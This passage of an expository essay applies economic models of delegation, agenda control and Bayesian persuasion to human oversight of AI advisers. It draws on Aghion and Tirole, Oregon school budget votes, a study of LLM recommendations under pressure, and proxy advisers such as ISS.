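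She may have to insist, because a well-informed subordinate can lose by helping his superior. If she finds the answer, she will choose her favourite project, which gives him only a fraction β of what his own favourite would. Aghion and Tirole show that when she holds the right to decide, he gains from making her investigation easier only if β is greater than e, the probability that he knows the answer himself. A subordinate who knows the answer 99 per cent of the time will therefore want to keep her uninformed unless their aims are almost identical. A credit model has no such preference, but a company that sells one might, if customers who examined the model's recommendations closely would buy less. A rival adviser would have more reason to reveal the evidence.

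Economists disagree about how much a veto is worth to a superior who can only approve or refuse. In 2002, Wouter Dessein compared letting a biased expert decide with hearing the expert's advice and then deciding oneself. *Behavioural feasible set* applies his result to AI and notes that handing over the decision is better only if the expert's preferences are close enough to the superior's.

Letting a biased expert decide can be better than asking for his advice, because he can't give detailed advice that his superior will believe. Suppose the right budget for a programme is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the expert knows the figure. He always wants 10 more than she does, so if he decides, the budget will be 10 too high. If he only advises and she takes his figure literally, he will add 10 to it. If she learns to subtract 10, he will add 20. In the standard model of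 such advice, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the right figure is above or below 30. She then chooses 65 or 15, and her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 18, so she would do better to let him decide, which gives an error of only 10. If he wanted 30 more than she did, she couldn't believe anything he told her. Choosing 50 every time would then give a typical error of 29, slightly better than the 30 from letting him decide.

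This argument assumes that the expert adjusts his advice to what his superior will do with it. A model that overstates every applicant's income by 10 per cent doesn't do this, so a bank that discovers the error can correct for it and still make the decision itself. Dessein's result is more relevant to systems whose developers train them on how people respond, as YouTube's engineers did with its recommendations.

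Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off than delegating the decision completely, unless the two sides' aims are very far apart. By contrast, *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* presents a model in which the prospect of a veto stops the expert from proposing poor projects that he would otherwise have carried out. If poor projects are common enough, keeping the veto is better than full delegation, however far apart the two sides' aims are. The veto may have this effect even if the superior never uses it, so a record of her overrides could show none of the effect.

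Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement between requiring approval and delegating fully, in which the subordinate starts a project without permission and the superior can stop it later at a cost. She intervenes only when switching to a better project is worth that cost. A company that reviews an AI agent's work only after the agent has acted is in much the same position.

### An adviser that needs no encouragement

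In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who loses control gets more effort from her subordinate in return. He works until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E)b, where E is the probability that she learns the projects' payoffs herself and b is the value of his favourite project to him. The less she investigates, the more often he gets his way, and the harder he works. A superior can therefore benefit from being overloaded.

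If an AI's effort e is fixed, a superior who checks its work less saves her own effort but gets no extra initiative from the AI. The company that makes the AI might respond to less checking, since it has little reason to improve a system whose advice customers ignore. But that incentive depends on thousands of customers, so one superior's restraint would hardly affect it.

With a fixed e, the model also gives the value of the right to overrule. Suppose the AI nearly always knows the answer (e = 0.99) and α is 0.9. The superior's payoff would be 0.897 if she kept the right to overrule the AI, and 0.891 if she gave it the decision outright and chose for herself only when it had no answer. Her formal authority therefore adds 0.006, less than 1 per cent of B. If α is 0.5, it adds about 0.13. Keeping the right never makes her worse off here, but it adds very little when the adviser is both well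 informed and closely aligned with her.

In the version by Athey and colleagues, a company has an AI and a human employee, and the employee is the one who needs encouragement. The AI finds the company's best project with probability E and no effort, while the employee has to work to find anything. The parameter α measures how well the employee's favourite project serves the company, and β measures how well the AI's choice suits the employee.

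If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing. With the same simple cost of effort as before, and b set at 1, the employee learns the answer with probability 1 − E. If the employee has the final say, the probability is 1 − βE. With E at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the employee's probability of learning the answer is 0.6 with the final say and 0.2 without it. Giving employees the final say therefore makes them investigate more. But 1 − βE has the same form as the superior's 1 − αe in Aghion and Tirole's model, so even employees with the final say investigate less as the AI improves.

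The employee's lost effort can outweigh the AI's contribution. Suppose α is 0.9 and the AI has the final say. Without an AI, the company's payoff is 0.90. An AI that finds the best project 44 per cent of the time reduces it to 0.72, because the employee puts in less effort. The AI has to succeed about 89 per cent of the time for the company to do as well as it did without one. These figures assume an employee who reacts strongly to losing influence. The loss would be smaller or absent if the employee reacted less.

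Athey and colleagues argue for a less reliable AI because of this lost effort. They sometimes even favour an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes enough to work at avoiding them. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Athey's example of a hiring manager who prefers people like himself. If an unbiased AI ranks the applicants, he has to work harder, reading all the applications to make a case for the ones he wants, though he is still biased. If the employer lets the AI overrule him instead, he loses his motivation.

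Leaving decisions to people in order to motivate them helps only where their effort still adds something, and in correspondence chess it now adds little.

Gans (2025) presents *AI as Strategist* as a thought experiment about how much an AI could achieve by persuasion alone. The AI is strong at analysing data and weaker at judgement. It recommends an action, and a manager either follows the recommendation, with some probability, or relies on his own view. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the manager 60 per cent. If he follows it half the time, he will make the right choice in 75 per cent of cases, and giving the AI formal control would raise this to 90 per cent. If he follows it 95 per cent of the time, he will be right in 88.5 per cent of cases, and formal control would add only 1.5 percentage points.

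Gans expects managers to agree with an AI most readily in fields with plenty of data, where he also expects its analysis to be best. The AI would then need the least formal authority where it was most capable, and an advisory-only rule would change the least there. His formula also assumes that managers are as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice, so their agreement doesn't act as a check on the AI.

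### What people will pay to decide

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game and ran it with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. The superior sees 36 cards. One is face up and pays each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one pays the superior 40, and another pays the subordinate 40 and the superior either 20 or 35, depending on the version. The rest pay nothing. Picking a face-down card at random would earn her about 2 points on average, so she does better taking the face-up card or following a recommendation. Each player can pay for a higher chance of seeing all the cards.

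The superiors chose cards much as the theory predicts. Those who saw the cards always chose their own best one, and those who didn't see them followed the subordinate's recommendation 94.1 per cent of the time.

Superiors behaved very differently when they could delegate the decision. In two versions, the subordinate's favourite card paid the superior 35 points, and she could expect to earn more by letting him decide, because he would then investigate more. According to the theory, every superior should have delegated, but they did so in only 35.5 per cent of rounds in one version and 42.7 per cent in the other, although those who delegated earned about 30 and 45 per cent more. Practice helped only a little. In a 50-round version with a larger reward for delegating, superiors still kept the decision in more than 40 per cent of the last 25 rounds.

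A dislike of being overruled seems to be part of the reason. Some superiors delegated the decision, found the card that was best for them, and saw the subordinate choose the one that was best for him. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than superiors who had received the same payoff without knowing which card was best for them.

Players with the right to decide also investigated more than the theory predicts, by about ten percentage points in one version. A real superior might therefore keep more control than the table above suggests. But the main game lasted only ten rounds, and the extra diligence probably would not last through thousands of loan reports.

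Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value deciding for its own sake. Each of 69 superiors stated the minimum effort a subordinate would have to make before she would let him decide. At that minimum, she should be indifferent between deciding herself and letting him decide. The researchers later offered her the chances and payoffs of each arrangement as a gamble, without mentioning who had made the decisions. If she cared only about the money and the risk, she should have valued the two gambles equally.

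On average, superiors valued the gamble from delegating 16.7 per cent more highly than the gamble from deciding themselves, so they had been giving up that much to be in charge. The premium was positive for 83 per cent of them and roughly doubled when the stakes doubled. A belief that they would be luckier if they took part doesn't explain the premium, because 91 per cent wouldn't pay anything to roll the dice themselves.

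The premium was smallest when the two players' interests were furthest apart. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may feel better about a decision that also benefits someone else.

### Does it matter when α is close to 1?

As in chess, losing real authority to a perfectly congruent adviser leaves the superior almost no worse off. If e is 0.99, she succeeds in investigating only 1 per cent of decisions, but her payoff is 0.99 out of a possible 1. Bartling and colleagues' results suggest that she might still miss making the decisions herself, perhaps more than she would with a less congruent adviser.

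But the participants in Fehr and colleagues' experiment gave up formal authority as well, and being overruled seems to have put them off delegating. A superior who signs an AI's recommendations still has the right to refuse, and nobody overrules her, so she may lose real authority without minding or even noticing.

A more serious problem is that she may be wrong about α. In the table's fourth row, she believes α is 0.9 and succeeds in investigating about 11 in every 100 decisions. If she is right about α, she should disagree with the AI in about one of those 11. If α is really 0.5, she will disagree in five or six and will probably realise that something is wrong.

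A superior who believes α is 0.99 will learn the answer in only about two cases out of 100, so she could need several hundred decisions to notice the same problem. One who believes the adviser is perfectly congruent and always informed will never look, so she will never notice it.

Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed and known, though they point out that a superior can raise it through recruitment, training and rules about what subordinates may do. For an AI, the nearest equivalent is choosing the system carefully and testing it on cases with known answers. The superior would have to repeat those tests whenever the developer updated the system, because she would learn almost nothing about the change from recommendations she approved without checking.

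## School budget votes and the power of whoever writes the proposal

The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model rubber-stamps because she doesn't know what her options are worth. But people who know exactly what they want and what they are voting on can also lose control of a decision, if someone else writes the proposal and they can only accept or reject it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much the proposer can gain in public votes on local budgets.

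### The worse the fallback, the bigger the budget

A school official proposes a budget, and voters approve or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget set in advance by law takes effect. The official wants the largest budget he can get, though not necessarily for selfish reasons. He may believe that more spending is good for the town.

Suppose one voter's choice settles the result. She wants a budget of 100, and she dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is 40, rejecting the proposal leaves her 60 short. She will therefore accept any budget that is less than 60 too high, and the official can win approval for nearly 160. If the fallback is 80, his limit is 120. For any fallback *f* below 100, the limit is 200 − *f*.

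| Fallback | Budget the official can get | Distance from what the voter wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 200 | 100 |
| 40 | almost 160 | 60 |
| 80 | almost 120 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 120 | 20 |

In the last row, the voter would gladly approve a cut, but the official doesn't propose one. In the first three rows, she votes yes willingly and with full information, but ends up barely better off than if the proposal had failed, because her right to refuse guarantees her only what she would get by refusing.

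Lowering the fallback lets officials get more money, even though it looks like a way to restrain them. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters could be better off if officials could raise some tax without voter approval. They also warned about "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before the US Congress that would have made agencies justify their spending from zero every five years. If overworked committees reviewed the requests carelessly, an agency running a programme that nobody wanted to close could use the threat of a zero budget to get a larger one.

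Another of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The best size for the new bridge shouldn't depend on how bad the old one is, but voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old one is worse. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

### What happened in Oregon

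Oregon's school districts were a good test of whether voters got the budgets they wanted. Each district could raise an amount based on its 1916 spending plus 6 per cent a year without a vote, and anything more needed the voters' approval. If voters rejected a proposal, the district fell back on that amount, which was comfortable in some districts because of what they happened to spend in 1916 and zero in many others. If voters got the budgets they wanted, these differences shouldn't have affected spending.

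Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Officials in districts with a fallback budget just below that level proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than officials in districts with one just above it, after allowing for differences in income, taxes and family size. This estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 per cent. The threat of closure was real, because some districts did close their schools for months after voters rejected a budget.

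Voters rejected the officials' first proposal in 42 of the 111 districts. On average, the second proposal in those districts was only about 1 per cent smaller, and in 19 of them it was the same or larger. Every district approved a budget by the fourth vote. Rejection mostly delayed what officials wanted, so the 38 per cent rejection rate overstates how much control voters had. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out for later votes as school closures came closer, and that some opponents changed their minds.

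The officials' power also came partly from voters' ignorance. Oregon's state government gave districts an average of $229 per student, and voters behaved as if this money didn't exist, so officials could spend it on top of the local budget. This raised their proposals by about 30 per cent. Many voters probably also thought a no vote would close the schools, when state aid would have kept them open. So the original model, in which voters know everything, explains only part of what happened.

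Better evidence came when Oregon changed the fallback. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its proposal could still spend at least as much as the year before. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

The model fits some places better than others. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* examined Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used low fallback budgets to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found a similar difference by size among 544 districts in New York State, where officials in small districts proposed budgets closer to what the typical voter wanted. Small-town superintendents presumably meet their voters in daily life, which may explain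 the difference.

The original model also assumes that voters don't think ahead, but a voter who expects a second, lower proposal has a reason to reject the first. *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters* (Rosenthal and Zame, 2022) showed that this foresight can eliminate or increase the official's gain from having two attempts, depending on what the voters want, but the official never does worse with two attempts than with one.

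Officials and voters can disagree about what to buy as well as how much to spend. Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, analysed 7,511 votes on borrowing for school buildings in eight states. Voters preferred more classrooms, while districts preferred upgrades such as athletic facilities. In 2000, California lowered the share of votes needed to approve this borrowing from two-thirds to 55 per cent. The researchers simulated keeping the two-thirds requirement and found that districts would have built much less, but the mix of projects would have changed only slightly. So making it easier for voters to refuse borrowing would have done little to get them the buildings they preferred.

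### Persuading a judge who makes no mistakes

Oregon's officials benefited because voters didn't know about state aid. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that an adviser can influence a decider to the adviser's benefit even when the decider reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the adviser gathered the evidence.

In their example, a judge has to convict or acquit each defendant, and she knows that 30 per cent are guilty. She considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. He has to report the result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

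Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. That is 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, so the investigation points to guilt in 60 cases and is right in 30 of them. The judge knows that each of these 60 defendants has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

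The prosecutor can win at most 60 convictions from the 100 cases. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely, so at most one innocent person can be convicted for each guilty one, and only 30 defendants are guilty. If she reasons correctly, her average belief that a defendant is guilty must stay at 30 per cent, but the prosecutor can choose how that belief varies between cases. He does best when she thinks guilt is 50 per cent likely in 60 cases and impossible in the other 40.

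The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The investigation changed 60 verdicts without increasing the number she got right. Her position is much like that of the voter who approves a budget of almost 160.

An outsider would find this hard to detect from the verdicts. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a court that convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If every prosecutor there has used this strategy, only half of those convicted, or 20 per cent of all defendants, are guilty.

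A stricter judge limits the prosecutor much more. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90 per cent likely, he can get at most 33 convictions, of which 30 are correct. Robertson found that the prosecutor still gains from persuasion when the judge is extremely averse to convicting innocent people, but only if he doesn't underestimate her aversion. A prosecutor who designed his investigation for a 50 per cent standard would get no convictions from a judge who required 90 per cent. An adviser therefore gains a lot by learning how much evidence the decider needs. A company that trains an AI on which recommendations its users accept would collect that information in the process.

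### When an AI writes the options

An AI that drafts a plan for a manager can put her in the voter's position. If she receives one plan shortly before a deadline, her alternative is to have no plan, so she may accept one that is well short of what she wanted, even if she understands it perfectly. Her fallback also gets worse if her department stops writing its own plans because the AI does it faster, much like the fallback dropping from 80 to 40 in the budget example.

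This matters even if the AI has no ambitions of its own, as long as its proposals lean in some direction, and there is some evidence that they do. *Behavioural feasible set* defines its title term as the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce after its developer has trained it to follow certain values. The experiments used 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the model has to recommend either continuing production while monitoring the contamination or halting production to find the source. Each model answered every question 50 times with neutral wording, and another 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, from competitors and from a financial crisis.

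With neutral wording, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the more cautious or ethical option every time. Pressure reversed GPT's usual recommendation in 15 of 60 cases and Claude's in 1 of 60. It reversed a small Llama model's recommendation in 20 of 30 cases before the model was trained to follow instructions and certain values, and in 5 of 57 cases afterward.

The Llama comparison probably exaggerates the effect of training. In the cases that counted, the untrained model had chosen the cautious option only 58 per cent of the time on average, so a small change was enough to reverse its preference. The paper's theory measures the distance between two sets of probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. On this measure, a model that recommends an option 99 per cent of the time has to move about three times as far to reach even odds as one that recommends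 it 90 per cent of the time (1.61 against 0.51).

A rigid adviser may still give very good advice, such as to stop contaminated production even though shareholders want higher profits. But when a manager has legitimate reasons to choose differently, explaining them to the AI may make no difference, and she can't change its training.

A second experiment asked the Llama model to rank five groups with competing claims on a company, such as shareholders, employees and customers. Before training, it put shareholders first in 69 per cent of rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. After training, it put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. The model's leaning had moved from shareholders to customers, and neither version came close to treating the groups equally. The models were small, and much more capable ones are now available. More importantly, the experiments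 measured only the models' recommendations. No managers took part, so the results can't show how much control any manager lost.

### Choosing what the score reveals

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) applies the prosecutor's strategy to algorithms. An organisation designs an algorithm that makes a prediction, and then either acts on the prediction or lets an employee decide. The employee has information that the algorithm lacks, but his aims differ somewhat from the organisation's. Xu proves that the organisation gains from letting him decide only if his information could lead him to either decision and the organisation would agree with him in either case.

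A simplified example, which ignores the social worker's own knowledge, shows how the design of a score can steer him. Suppose an algorithm can sort 100 reports of child maltreatment into 40 with an 80 per cent chance that the child is in danger and 60 with a 40 per cent chance. The agency wants to investigate every case with a risk above 30 per cent, but the social worker finds investigations burdensome and investigates only if the risk is at least 60 per cent. If he sees the accurate scores, he will investigate 40 cases.

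But the agency could have the algorithm label 80 cases "high risk", the 40 most dangerous and 40 of the others. The average risk among these is exactly 60 per cent, so he will investigate all 80. The agency has doubled the number of investigations by giving him less information, even though he makes every decision himself and knows exactly what the label means.

Xu proved that in some situations the best algorithm for the organisation works this way, giving full information on one side and less on the other. Requiring a person to make the decision or requiring the most accurate algorithm possible can also worsen results by the organisation's standards. If 70 of the 100 reports were in the more dangerous group, the average risk would be 68 per cent, and a social worker with no scores would investigate every case. With accurate scores, he would drop 30 of them.

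These mathematical results assume an employee who reasons perfectly and whose aims the organisation knows. Xu notes that real users might detect an algorithm that withholds information and stop trusting it. The agency in the example also means well, but a company that designs a score to sell more of its own products might not.

People who reason imperfectly can also be influenced in other ways. *Behavioural feasible set* cites older experiments in which people chose differently depending on how a choice was worded or which option took effect by default. Defaults are especially important for AI advice. If a company's software carries out each recommendation unless a reviewer objects within an hour, the recommendation becomes the fallback, and a reviewer who is too busy to look approves it by doing nothing.

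### How a decider can regain control

The proposer has much less power if voters can amend the proposal. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, say the proposer's power comes from voters being unable to move a proposal closer to what they want. If the voter who wants 100 can amend the official's proposal, she changes 160 to 100. He will still make a proposal, because he prefers 100 to the fallback of 40. But if the fallback is 120, he will propose nothing, and she will need the right to make her own proposal to get 100.

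Asking for more options helps only if they come from someone with different aims. If the official supplies them all, he can offer 160, 175 and 190, and the voter will choose 160. Suppose instead that someone who wants low spending can put a rival budget of 70 to the vote. That is only 30 below the 100 the voter wants, so the official has to propose less than 130 to beat it. His rival then has to propose more, and they keep adjusting until both budgets are close to 100. Competing AI advisers might likewise move their proposals toward what a manager wants if she can tell which proposal is better.

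She can also improve the fallback, as Oregon did. Raising it from 40 to 80 reduces the largest budget she will approve from almost 160 to almost 120, even if she never amends anything. A company could do this by keeping last year's plan in force until it approves a new one, or keeping enough staff to write a decent plan without the AI. This is often the most practical remedy because, unlike amending a plan well, it doesn't require the manager to know what the ideal plan would look like. The voter knew she wanted 100, but a manager who can't tell how to improve the AI's plan gains little from the right to edit it.

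Similarly, the judge could order her own test. If it identified every innocent person among the 60 defendants the prosecutor's investigation pointed to, she would convict only the 30 who were guilty.

Sending a plan back for revision is much weaker than revising it oneself, especially for a group. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied a chair who can make several proposals in a row, each of which replaces the current policy if a majority approves it. In their example, adapted here to a board with three voting members, the chair wants plan R most, then Q, then P, and likes the current policy least. The members rank the options as follows:

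| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current policy | R | Q | P |
| 2 | Q | P | Current policy | R |
| 3 | P | Current policy | R | Q |

The chair proposes P, then Q, then R, and each wins by two votes to one. The board ends up with R, although all three members prefer the current policy. The outcome is the same even if the members think ahead. If they reject P in the first vote, the chair can still get Q with his two remaining proposals. Members 1 and 3 prefer R to Q, so they vote for P, knowing that it will lead to R.

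Ali and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, the chair gets his favourite outcome in a wide range of such situations. The result depends on a deadline. Other researchers have found that the chair has much less power in negotiations without one. The result also doesn't cover groups in which any member has a veto. In this example, the board wouldn't end up with R if any one of the three had a veto. A manager who decides alone already has a veto, so she can't be led step by step to a plan she likes less than the one she started with. A committee that has an AI redraft its plan after every vote could be led to such a plan if whoever controls the drafts has a favourite.

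## Investors who vote as proxy advisers recommend

Shareholders also vote on proposals that other people have written. At an American company, they vote each year on who should sit on the board, whether executives' pay is reasonable, and any proposals from other shareholders. Most vote by proxy, which means sending in their votes before the meeting. Investment funds and pension funds cast most of the votes, and many buy recommendations from a proxy adviser, a firm that has no vote of its own. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis have more than 90 per cent of the market for this advice. American regulators call fund managers "investment advisers", but here the fund managers receive the advice and decide how to vote.

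Investors buy voting advice mainly because they have so many ballots to cast. Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice*, report that the fund manager Vanguard voted on 184,521 items at 13,490 companies in 2022. Spending ten minutes on each item would take more than 30,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 17 people. The largest public pension funds pay between $50,000 and $500,000 a year for advice.

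A fund also has little to gain from studying a ballot. Suppose the right result would make a company worth $10 million more. A fund that owns a thousandth of the company would gain $10,000 from studying the ballot, but only if its vote changed the result. Câmara and colleagues found that the margin was under 5 per cent in only 2.7 per cent of elections.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, added to the demand for proxy advice. In 2003 it required fund managers to adopt written policies for voting in their clients' interests. The next year, its staff wrote letters indicating that managers with a conflict of interest could deal with it by following a proxy adviser's recommendations. The staff withdrew the letters in 2018. Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, conceded in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in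 Proxy Voting*, that managers may have come to see the advice as legal protection. A manager who followed the advice could cite it if anyone questioned her vote.

### Two estimates of ISS's influence

Chief executives court ISS. *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) quotes a Delaware judge, Leo Strine, who wrote that powerful chief executives "come on bended knee" to ISS's offices in Maryland. Aghion and Tirole thought that being courted was a sign of real authority, but executives might be overestimating ISS's influence. Earlier estimates of the share of votes it could move ranged from about 14 per cent to a third or more.

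Choi and colleagues estimated that a recommendation from ISS shifted 6 to 10 per cent of votes in uncontested elections, in which nobody runs against the company's candidates. They thought that popular accounts had mistaken agreement for influence. When ISS recommends against a director who has missed half the board's meetings, for example, some of the investors who withhold their votes would have done so anyway. Much of ISS's apparent influence disappeared once the researchers accounted for the facts about each case that matter to investors.

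This method can control only for facts that the researchers can measure. If ISS and investors both dislike something that is missing from the data, the method will overestimate ISS's influence on votes.

In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko describes how she and Yao Shen avoided this problem by using one of ISS's own rules. When ISS advised on executive pay in 2010 and 2011, it looked closely only at companies whose returns to shareholders were below the median for their industry. Companies just below and just above the median were otherwise much alike, but ISS opposed the pay plans of 25 per cent of those just below and only 10 per cent of those just above.

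Shareholder support also dropped abruptly at the cutoff, and Malenko and Shen attributed the drop to the extra negative recommendations. In essence, they divided the drop in average support by the increase in the share of companies receiving a negative recommendation, and found that one such recommendation lowers support for a plan by 25 percentage points. If 15 more companies in every 100 receive one, average support should fall by 3.75 points (0.15 × 25). Malenko and Shen found no such drop in samples for which ISS had not applied the rule.

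Pay votes don't bind the board, but companies tend to change their pay practices when more than 20 per cent of votes are against a pay plan. A proxy adviser's negative recommendation could raise the votes against a plan from 5 per cent to 30 per cent.

The two estimates differ partly because they cover different ballots. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) cites figures for 713 institutional investors. Their support was about 27 points lower for pay plans that ISS opposed and about 18 points lower for uncontested directors it opposed. These raw gaps reflect both investors who already agreed with ISS and investors it influenced, but they suggest that ISS has less influence on votes on directors than on votes on pay.

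The methods also differ if an investor learned about the director's missed meetings from ISS's report. Choi and colleagues' method attributes her vote to the missed meetings, whereas Malenko and Shen's would attribute it to ISS. Choi and colleagues concluded that much of ISS's influence comes from gathering the facts its customers care about. An investor who reads those facts and decides for herself keeps some control, although ISS chose which facts to report.

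The 25-point effect therefore includes votes by investors whom ISS persuaded and by investors who never read its report. Malenko and Shen found a larger effect where more of the shareholders were institutions with small stakes or high turnover. Those investors have the least reason to do their own research, so much of the effect probably comes from investors deferring to ISS. The estimate applies only to pay votes at companies near the cutoff in those two years, though simpler estimates for other companies and years were similar.

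### Voting with ISS almost every time

Some investors almost always follow the advice, which critics call "robovoting". Rose, a law professor at Ohio State University, counted 114 institutional investors, together managing more than $5 trillion, that voted in lockstep with ISS or Glass Lewis in 2020. He also cites the American Council for Capital Formation, which found 175 managers who voted with ISS more than 95 per cent of the time and 82 who did so 99 per cent of the time.

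Both counts come from critics of the industry. Rose wrote his report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and the council is a free-market group that has spent more than a decade collecting companies' complaints about proxy advisers. Being critics may affect how Rose and the council interpret the counts, but it doesn't make the counts wrong.

Voting with ISS 95 per cent of the time is weak evidence that an investor follows its advice. About 95 per cent of ballot items are routine, according to Lux and colleagues, and nearly everyone votes the same way on them. An investor who voted with ISS on those items and tossed a coin on the rest would match ISS on 97.5 per cent of all items. Rose's investors matched their adviser at least 99.5 per cent of the time, which is much harder to do by chance. If they disagreed only on contentious items, they rejected the advice on at most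 a tenth of them.

A fund can follow its proxy adviser's recommendations without doing anything, because the adviser's software fills in the ballot and can submit it automatically unless the fund intervenes. With both functions switched on, the adviser is closer to an agent than to a tool. Daly said that managers can override the default, but that everyone knows how much effort that takes. In 2019 the SEC considered making proxy advisers leave contested ballots blank, so that a fund that did nothing would abstain. It dropped the idea the following year, partly because funds would have had more work to do in less time.

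The largest asset managers are more independent. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at the large American companies in the S&P 500. ISS supported more than 70 per cent of shareholder proposals in the 2016 and 2017 voting seasons, while four of the largest managers supported between 14 and 33 per cent. These figures come from a co-founder of BlackRock, which has an interest in looking independent. But Lux and colleagues also cite academic research in which index funds sided with management 55.5 per cent of the time when management and ISS disagreed.

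Lux and colleagues conclude that smaller managers defer to ISS because they can't afford their own analysis. They cite a study by Brav, Cain and Zytnick, in which ISS's opposition to management was associated with a 50.7-point drop in support among institutions but only a 1.8-point drop among individual shareholders, who mostly don't see ISS's advice. If ISS were just identifying bad proposals, they argue, individuals would have opposed them too. Their argument isn't convincing, because an individual who barely reads the ballot could easily miss a bad pay plan that a careful institution would catch without ISS's help. Large managers may also vote differently from smaller ones because they have different goals.

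### Who writes the voting policy

A fund that votes as its proxy adviser recommends can look passive even if it made its choices in advance. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, by Edwin Hu, Nadya Malenko and Jonathon Zytnick, studies this practice. Before the voting season, a fund tells the adviser what it wants, such as stricter treatment of directors who sit on too many boards. The adviser applies that policy to each ballot, and the fund can accept the result or change it by hand. According to a review of the paper by ECGI, a European institute for research on corporate governance, about 80 per cent of the funds studied received customised advice, which differed from the adviser's standard recommendation on more than 20 per cent of ballots.

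Suppose a fund's policy is to oppose any director with more than four board seats. A director with six is up for election, and the software votes against him without anyone at the fund reviewing the vote. If the fund had set the limit at seven, it would have voted for him. The fund therefore controlled this vote, although its record would show only that it accepted the adviser's recommendation.

Hu and colleagues also looked for votes that people had cast by hand. The software submits automatic votes on a set date, so they treated a vote on any other date as a sign that someone had intervened. Funds with custom policies were more likely to intervene in this way on contentious ballots. The researchers suggest that a custom policy handles routine votes and leaves staff more time for hard ones. But the date of a vote doesn't show what the person knew or whether different advice would have changed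 her vote.

A policy gives a fund less control if someone else wrote it or if it leaves the answer open. Some funds buy a ready-made policy with a theme such as climate. Others may have rules that call for judging each case individually, which leaves the decision to whoever applies them. Matthew Souther and Choonsik Lee, writing for ECGI, found that such "case-by-case" rules rose from less than 15 per cent of the ISS guidelines that applied to shareholder proposals in 2010 to nearly 45 per cent in 2021.

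Fund managers have also begun to let their investors choose the voting policy. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that 507,000 investors were taking part in Vanguard's scheme by July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. Weighted by assets, 38 per cent of their selections were for a policy aligned with the company board's recommendations. Those investors chose freely, but their choice lets boards' recommendations guide votes meant to hold boards to account.

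The SEC's December 2026 *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirms that managers need not vote at all if their clients agree. Those who do vote should investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The SEC also accepts mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes.

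SEC chairman Paul Atkins wants managers to rely less on any single source of advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). But mirror voting could give proxy advisers more influence. Suppose index funds hold 25 per cent of a company and funds that automatically follow ISS hold 20 per cent. If the index funds vote in the same proportions as everyone else, they no longer affect the result, and ISS's followers cast 20 of the remaining 75 votes, or about 27 per cent. This would not happen if the automatic followers stopped voting instead.

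### Competition between proxy advisers

When a fund doesn't check the advice, its votes depend on the adviser's aims. In Câmara and colleagues' model, funds differ in how much weight they give a proposal's social benefits compared with its financial return. Each adviser picks one weight and recommends whatever is best at that weight. An adviser profits most by picking the average of its customers' weights, counting customers more heavily if they care more about their voting records.

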